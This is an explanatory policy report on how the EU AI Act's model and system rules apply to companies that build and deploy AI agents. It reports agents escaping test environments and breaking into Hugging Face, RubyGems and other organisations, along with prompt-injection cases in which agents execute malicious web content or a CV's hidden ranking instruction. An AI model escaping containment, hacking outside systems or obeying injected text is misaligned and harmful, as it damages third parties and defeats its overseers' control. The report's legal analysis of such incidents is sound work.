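# Whether frontier-model regulation reaches the companies that build and deploy AI agents

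## Who builds an agent and whom frontier-model laws address

Frontier-model laws regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as those who have trained, or begun training, a model with more than a set amount of computation.

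An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on the outside world, such as a web browser or a payment service. Many companies that sell agents have never trained a large model. They rent one, connect it to tools and sell the result to other companies that deploy it. Whether a frontier-model law binds these companies depends on its definitions. Where it does not, another party in the supply chain may still be able to control what the agent does.

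### From the model to the shop

A hypothetical ten-person company, which later sections use as a test case, sells small shops an agent that reorders stock. The company rents a frontier model through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. It gives the model a browser, an email account and a payment card. A shopkeeper types in a goal, such as keeping the drinks fridge full for under €300 a week, and the agent decides what to order and buys it.

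The company's software then runs a loop. It sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the shopkeeper's goal, notes saved from earlier weeks and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, perhaps to open a wholesaler's price page. The software carries out the request, adds the page's contents to the text and sends everything back to the model, which outputs the next request. This repeats until the order has gone through. Only the software directly accesses the wholesaler's website and the card. This software is called the scaffolding, and it consists of the instructions, memory, tools and control loop that make a model into an agent.

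The chain begins with the model developer, which trains the model. A cloud host may run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. The agent builder (the ten-person company) comes next, followed by the deployer (the shop), which uses the agent under its own authority, and the user, who types in the goal. The agent also acts on other parties: the wholesaler whose website it uses, the email service and the card network. They may have no contract with the builder and may not know that software placed the order.

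The names for these roles vary between papers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) calls the agent builder an integrator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the same company a deployer and uses "user" for the organisation that EU law calls the deployer.

| Role | EU AI Act | Teichmann | Reed and colleagues | Stock-ordering example |
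|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Foundation model provider | Developer | The company that trained the rented model |
| Agent builder | Provider of an AI system | Integrator | Deployer | The ten-person company |
| Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | User | The shop |

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffolding and runs the product. Two companies can also share a role. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells Breeze, where customers fill in templates to make their own agents on OpenAI models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

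### What the builder adds

The builder decides what information the agent gets, what it stores, which systems it can access and when it needs human approval. Each of these choices can create a risk that did not exist when the developer tested the model. If the stock-ordering company lets its agent pay without approval, a misread price can lead to a purchase. If the agent also saves that price in its memory, it may repeat the purchase every week.

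Prompt injection shows how the two contributions combine. The term refers to text, often hidden in a web page or an email, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers found in 2025 that Comet, a browser agent made by the search company Perplexity, could execute malicious page content as commands, and that crafted links could extract data from services connected to it. A model developer can measure how often its model follows such text in general, but not what an attacker could gain from a particular shop's card and inbox, because it does not know that the agent has access to them.

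Reed and colleagues argue more generally that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not their eventual uses. Agent builders customise the model for the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The organisation that uses the agent understands its own business best but may know nothing of flaws in the model or the agent. Some risks arise only when parts supplied by different companies interact, so nobody could have found them before the agent went into use.

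*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real case close to the invented one. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which meant choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models and better oversight, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are too few to estimate a failure rate, but good results in one did not carry over to the other even though the model's developer was running the trial itself.

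### Whose models agents run on

The best count of deployed agents is the Index by Staufer and colleagues, a snapshot as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided and change something in its environment. It also had to be significant, as measured by search volume or GitHub stars, a developer valuation of at least $1 billion, or the developer's membership of certain industry and safety groups. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skill. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, without running tests.

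Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat applications with tools, 13 are platforms for automating business workflows and five are browser agents. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of them, and Chinese companies make five. Nearly all depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Nine of the 13 business platforms let the customer choose among models from different developers.

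Only four of the 30 agents have a public safety document (a "system card") about the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the model. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Companies may test their agents and keep the results private. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four offered substantive comments.

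These figures describe the large end of the market. The Index leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it would exclude the stock-ordering agent regardless of sales. It mentions a public directory that lists over 600 agent systems and products. A company of ten cannot plausibly train a frontier model, so an even larger share of small builders presumably rely on rented or downloaded models, though nobody seems to have counted.

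### Why the laws start with the developer

This concentration is a reason to regulate developers. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, and a regulator with a small staff can do the same. Teichmann draws further reasons from the structure of the AI Act. Developers control the architecture, the training data and the built-in safety mechanisms. They also know how much computation they used, so lawmakers can base a threshold on that number. And they can foresee generic risks, such as a model's capacity to produce malware or make it easier to design a chemical weapon.

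The last of these is the strongest reason, because a model's dangerous capabilities carry over into every product built on it. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, thousands of agent builders have the same problem and few could fix it. It makes sense to place the duty on the one company that can act once for everyone downstream.

The argument weakens when the harm comes from how the agent is configured. The rented model's training does not determine whether the stock-ordering agent has a spending limit. Gardhouse and colleagues object to what they call artifact-centric regulation, or rules organised around discrete models or systems, because such rules will likely miss risks that arise when agents operate in real settings. Reed and colleagues object to putting the whole burden on any single party, because that party would be responsible for matters it neither knows about nor controls.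 They would keep primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, but have regulators also take into account what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

Early drafts of the EU's AI Act dealt only with end uses, as Teichmann recalls, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act therefore has separate rules for AI systems, with duties for builders and deployers, though how many agents those rules cover is a separate question. Agent companies are unsure who will be held responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one that warned investors of possible claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

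### Chokepoints and the conditions for using them

Lawmakers who cannot easily reach thousands of builders can instead work through a chokepoint, a party whose service many agents need and which can therefore identify, restrict or refuse them. Model developers, cloud hosts, websites and payment networks are all candidates.

The legal literature on gatekeepers has worked on this problem for forty years. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to the version in which they prevent it by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces his four criteria:

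- The misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

For agents, Kraakman's criteria reduce to whether a party can detect the harmful conduct, can stop it, is hard to bypass and has a reason to act. This paraphrase departs from the original on incentives. Kraakman was asking when to impose liability, so weak private incentives counted in favour of a legal duty. A chokepoint can also work without a legal duty if refusing bad agents is already in the party's commercial interest.

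Gatekeepers differ in how much they can detect and stop. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away parties that look bad on simple criteria, from chaperones, who can monitor and influence a client more closely through a continuing relationship. The shop's card issuer sees a merchant and an amount and can decline the payment, so it can act as a bouncer. Whoever runs the model receives the agent's instructions and the results of each tool call that the scaffolding passes back, and could in principle act as a chaperone, though at much greater cost. Contracts are one way to create such a relationship. *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators requiring firms to write inspection rights over third parties into their contracts and to punish violations, and warns that bad design would give those firms broad, unaccountable authority.

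In many internet cases, whether a rule worked depended on how easily people could bypass the intermediary it regulated. Mann argued in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* that payment firms make effective control points because the market is highly concentrated and illicit sellers struggle to find another way to take money. Peer-to-peer networks made regulation harder by removing the central service that a rule could target. Open-weight models seem to be the nearest equivalent for agents, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement. When a developer closes a builder's API account, the builder can switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough for the job.

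Scholars disagree about whether companies will act without being made to. Spier and Van Loo (2025) write in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that courts and legislatures largely exempted online platforms from liability, partly on the speculation that market incentives would lead them to police bad actors anyway. Mann thought this was roughly true of viruses, spam and hacking, where intermediaries were already making substantial efforts. Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. That description fits model developers poorly, because they earn money on each request an agent sends, including harmful ones.

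Using a gatekeeper, even a willing and well-placed one, is justified only if it works better than the alternative. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which is about corporate wrongdoing, supports gatekeeper liability only where combining it with direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other regimes would, and argues that this is very hard to show. The ten-person company has a name, an address and customers who can sue it, so direct rules may be enough for ordinary mistakes. The case for using a gatekeeper is stronger when builders can't be found or couldn't pay a judgment.

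Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, which is already visible with agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. This may protect customers, but it may also protect the banks' control over them. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) cautions against presuming that either platforms or agent companies represent users' interests. A blanket refusal would stop a fraudulent payment agent, but it would also stop the shop's agent from checking whether the account has enough money to restock the fridge.

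## When the EU's general-purpose model rules apply to an agent builder

Chapter V of the EU AI Act (Articles 51 to 56) imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The ten-person company with the stock-ordering agent rents such a model, which does not make it the model's provider. It could become one only by retraining the model on a very large scale, which is beyond almost any small company, or by selling its agent in the EU when the model's developer has ruled out that market. Otherwise the chapter affects an agent only through the company that trained the underlying model.

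### Who counts as a model provider

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality" and be able to perform many distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawyers and officials now disagree about what that exception means for agents that escape during testing.

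The definition sets no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model should count if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much. There are exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech falls outside the definition if it can do nothing else, and a model below the threshold can fall inside if it is unusually capable. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

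The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Selling access through an API counts as placing it on the market. An agent builder that connects to that API may be the provider of an AI system, a separate role with its own duties. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a similar case, in which a company builds a customer-facing chatbot on someone else's model, fine-tunes the model modestly and sells the chatbot under its own brand. That company remains only a system provider, and so does the stock-ordering company.

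Article 53 gives every model provider four duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Supply documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems.
- Maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the two documentation duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

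Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that place it in this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones but, according to the guidelines, not by pointing to its safeguards.

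### Becoming a provider by changing a model

Many agent builders fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A company that does this to someone else's model is a downstream modifier, and the Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the resulting model. The European Commission thinks this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

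Suppose the rented model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which puts the one-third threshold at about 1.7 × 10²⁶. The stock-ordering company fine-tunes the model on several years of wholesale orders, using 10²² FLOP, or 0.002% of the original training compute. It would have to do this more than 16,000 times to reach the threshold. Even 10²² FLOP is a lot for a firm of ten. It is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens (word fragments), by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

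Developers don't always disclose how much compute they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the relative one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| What the builder does | Its training compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Model provider? |
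|---|---|---|---|
| Writes scaffolding around a rented model | 0 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Fine-tunes a model known to have taken 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Fine-tunes a systemic-risk model, original compute unknown | 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Fine-tunes another general-purpose model, original compute unknown | 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | No, but within a factor of about three |
| Sells an agent in the EU on a model whose developer excluded the EU | 0 | None | Yes |

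For the model in the example, the fallback threshold is fifty times lower than the true one. If the developer doesn't disclose the model's training compute, a builder could therefore become a provider through training that would not make a better-informed competitor one. Few builders will come near either threshold. The closest will be those that fine-tune small models, because a third of the original model's training compute is then a small amount.

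A builder that fine-tunes a model through the developer's API may not count as the modifier. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the model's weights (its learned parameters) may be an important factor. When a builder uploads its examples and the developer's servers do the training, the weights stay with the developer.

A modifier that meets the test for becoming a provider must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary only for its own changes. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. In 2025 the Commission conceded that few modifications might meet the test and called it "primarily forward-looking". The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in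 exceptional circumstances".

### Models whose developers exclude the EU

The last row of the table involves no training. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to a builder in the United States, and the builder sells its agent in France. The European Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market with the agent, and the developer is the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside AI systems meant for the EU, the agent builder becomes the model's provider instead.

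That company would have to provide technical documentation of the model's training and a summary of the training data, without having had access to either. If the model had systemic risk, the company would presumably have to meet the Article 55 duties as well. It is hard to see how ten people could comply. The rule makes more sense as a deterrent. It stops a developer from ruling out EU use of its model while builders bring the model in anyway, and it gives builders a strong reason to check the licence before they sell in Europe.

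### What a compute test misses

Scaffolding uses no training compute, so changing it cannot make a builder a model provider. The stock-ordering company can remove the approval step or connect new tools without changing the model's parameters.

Compute is also a poor guide to some changes in the model itself. A short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the compute it uses has little to do with how much harm follows. Distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar problem. Under the European Commission's counting rules for systemic-risk models, the company need not count the compute used to train the "parent" model, although it must count the compute used to generate non-public training data. It can therefore give the new model much of the parent's ability while counting only a small fraction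 of the compute used to train the parent.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy but defends it as practical, because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data into a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. In the guidelines, the Commission justifies the high threshold by arguing that when a modifier uses more than a third of the original compute, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how systemic risk will change, so someone else should assess it. This implies that the original developer should be able to anticipate smaller modifications and cover them in its own assessment.

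That division of work is fair for ordinary fine-tuning, but less convincing for a builder that deliberately removes safeguards. The Commission could argue that even a tiny modification makes the builder a provider if it is dangerous, because the criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of such a change. It would then have to explain why it told modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third.

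The general-purpose model rules don't cover scaffolding because the AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Whether that leaves a gap depends on how much the system rules require of a given agent, and their heaviest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

### What reaches agents through the developer

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's help desk explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

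Article 53 helps builders by requiring the developer to give companies that integrate its model enough documentation to understand what the model can do and where it fails. A builder can also complain formally to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it believes the developer has infringed the Act. Developers of smaller open-source models are exempt from providing this documentation, but builders lose little because the exemption applies only if the developer publishes information on the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and use.

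Agent-like abilities also affect which developers face the heavier duties. The European Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII sets out the criteria, and the Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Designation adds no duties for companies that build agents on the model, but it requires the model's developer to test for the risks those agents could create.

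The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter asks providers of systemic-risk models to consider autonomy and agentic use when they assess and reduce risk. They should evaluate a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will be used with, since a model that is harmless as a chatbot may behave differently with a browser and a command line. They must also monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. By signing, they committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

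These duties cover part of what the compute test leaves out. A developer that tests its model in a realistic purchasing agent can find weaknesses and train the model to reduce them, though it still won't know how a particular builder has configured its own agent. Most of that builder's failures wouldn't concern the AI Office either, because the Act reserves systemic risk for harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". If an agent ordered €2,000 of unwanted lemonade, the shop, the builder and perhaps the wholesaler would have to resolve it.

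### The AI Office's powers

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

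A recall would affect agent builders more abruptly than anything else in the chapter. If the Commission took a model off the EU market, every agent running on it would need a different model, however careful its builder had been.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office directly supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest. ChatGPT Agent therefore falls under the AI Office, while the stock-ordering agent falls under a national authority even if both use the same OpenAI model. The Office has limited staff for this work, with 40 of its 140 employees working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s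 AI Office*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. All received them as model providers. A builder that only rents a model has nothing to report under Articles 53 and 55.

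### Incidents during testing

The first serious test of these powers involves agents run by the model developers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security evaluations. The fault in Anthropic's case lay partly in the set-up around the model. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, gave Claude real internet access when it should have had only a simulation. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

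OpenAI handled an earlier incident differently. In May its agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site where programmers share code for the Ruby language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report.

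It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv notes that the Act does not settle how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out. Any other incident must lead to a kind of harm that the Act lists for AI systems, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Four days without new accounts on a code repository might not qualify as such harm, but a break-in by the model could well count as a cyberattack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

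The rules may not cover models in testing at all. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider testing outside the rules because of the exception for research and development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that it is unclear how the Office's powers apply to a model that its developer has not released.

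The Commission has given two different answers on when the rules apply. It told Soares that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, from pre-training until the developer retires it. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, and that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under the first answer, but not the second, poor containment during testing can be a breach even if no agent escapes.

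The Act's text gives some support to the lifecycle view. Its recitals call for measures along the "entire" lifecycle of a model, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The guidelines go further and treat everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run, before or after release, as the same model. If the model that escaped came from the same run as one already on sale, the Commission can treat it as a version of that model and treat its tests as part of the continuous risk assessment that Article 55 requires.

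If the developer has released nothing from that run, the Commission's position is much weaker. It could argue that an escaped agent had placed its own model on the EU market, but the Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which does not describe hacking a company. It could instead rely on the guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market when its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. That could cover an unreleased model that does much of a developer's engineering, but probably not one that exists only in a test environment.

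### Formal action since October 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, convened the Act's scientific panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss these incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek. It dates the developers' replies to 24 November.

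The Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December but might not decide until January 2027, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also indicated that the Commission could get around the research exception by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

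Even a successful case may change little about how developers run agents internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in his comments to Soares that a provider can respond to an order against one model by saying it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Such limits would restrict an agent's tools, which the one-third test does not measure.

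## What the EU's rules for AI systems require of agent builders and deployers

The AI Act's rules for AI systems cover an agent's tools, instructions and memory. The builder, as the system's provider, and the deployer have few duties under these rules unless the agent counts as high-risk, and the high-risk duties start only in December 2027.

### Agents as AI systems

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that an agent meets every element. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers everything from an agent that asks before each step to one that never asks. An agent that saves notes and behaves differently because of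 them adapts after deployment, and one that buys drinks influences its environment. The European Commission is more cautious about calling every agent an AI system, because the law doesn't define "agent" and people use the word for many different things.

The stock-ordering company is the provider under Article 3(3) because it develops the agent and sells it under its own name, and the shop is the deployer under Article 3(4). A shopkeeper who assembled an agent for her own business would be both, because a company that puts a system into service for its own use is also its provider. Someone who uses an agent for personal purposes is not a deployer. A US builder that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one because Article 2 covers providers wherever they are established (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

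The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added the term "Agentic AI" to it. The term appears in a list of technology codes that testing bodies use when they apply for official designation, and it creates no duties for anyone who builds an agent.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain at length. Under the first, which is based on product safety law, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

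The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that serve only automation, convenience or efficiency don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In the European Commission's draft example of household gas appliances, software that optimises combustion can be a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only sets heating schedules can't. Under the draft, "purely financial loss" doesn't count as endangerment either, so an agent that only loses a shop's money is not high-risk by this route, regardless of the amount.

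The second route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list covers only specific uses within each area, such as filtering job applications and scoring an individual's creditworthiness. It does not include buying stock for a shop.

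Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same software can therefore fall into different classes. An agent with a browser and an inbox is high-risk if the provider sells it to screen job applicants, but ordinarily isn't if the provider sells it to reorder drinks. Autonomy and access to tools don't by themselves determine the class, so a builder could give its agent unrestricted control of a company's bank account without making it high-risk.

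Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class either. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement can't alter the purpose for which a provider intends a system. A tool that materially influences a hiring decision may therefore be high-risk even when a manager makes the final choice, as Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A builder also can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among one agent that reads CVs, another that ranks people and a third that writes the emails. The draft treats the agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

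Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but pose little risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that ranks applicants by their likely performance almost certainly profiles them.

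### Assistants that can do anything

Intended purpose is easy to apply to an agent with one job. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, which can both order stock and sort job applications, because its builder may have described neither use.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not "consistently" limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not exempt the system if the provider's advertisements or examples promote the same use. For example, if a company's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows the assistant shortlisting candidates, the assistant is high-risk.

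The Commission's reading prevents builders from avoiding the high-risk duties by leaving an agent's purpose vague, but it stretches the Act's definition of "intended purpose". Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has specified, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside that purpose. The Commission comes close to treating a use as intended even if the provider has not mentioned it. Its reading is more persuasive when a builder advertises an assistant for any office task, which would include recruitment, than when the builder has simply written little. The guidelines would not bind a court.

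A builder's obvious response is to exclude every use listed in Annex III and remove conflicting examples from its sales materials. This would cost little, but some customers would still use the assistant for recruitment. Under Article 25, the Act may then treat those customers as the providers.

The guidelines still seem to be a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to four agents.

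| Agent | What its builder sells it for | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writing, testing and deploying software | Normally no | The builder intends it as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network |
| Recruitment agent | Screening CVs and ranking applicants | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) | The agent only arranges interviews, which may qualify as a narrow procedural task |
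| Stock-ordering agent | Buying supplies within a budget | No | The builder adds a feature that decides which individual customers may buy on credit |
| General assistant | Any office or personal task | Yes, under the draft guidelines | The builder excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials |

Whether the credit example in the third row falls within the creditworthiness category depends on whom the agent assesses. The category covers natural persons, so an agent that checks only whether wholesalers are solvent, using company accounts, falls outside it.

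### Building a high-risk agent

If the ten-person company sells a recruitment agent, it will need a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for employers once the high-risk rules apply. The agent's design will have to allow human oversight and provide adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The company will assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and simplify parts of their quality management.

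The risk management duty in Article 9 applies throughout the system's life. The company must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test whether the measures work. An obvious risk for a recruitment agent is prompt injection, in which an applicant could hide an instruction in her CV to rank her first.

Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A builder can do this for an agent with four fixed tools, but not for one with an unrestricted browser, which can do whatever any website allows. The builder would have to limit that agent to certain sites or accept an incomplete inventory. They also recommend enforcing access limits with ordinary software outside the generative model. Such software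 will still block the payroll database if malicious text in a CV leads the model to try to open it, whereas an instruction to the model may fail.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risky situations and substantial changes. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For a recruitment agent, a useful log would contain each tool call, the text it returned, the model version and anything the agent saved to memory, but the Act doesn't specify these items. The relevant information may also be split among several companies, since the model developer processes the prompts, the builder's scaffolding makes the tool calls and the employer sends the emails. Six months may also be too short, because an employer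 that hires twice a year could take longer to notice that its agent rejects older applicants.

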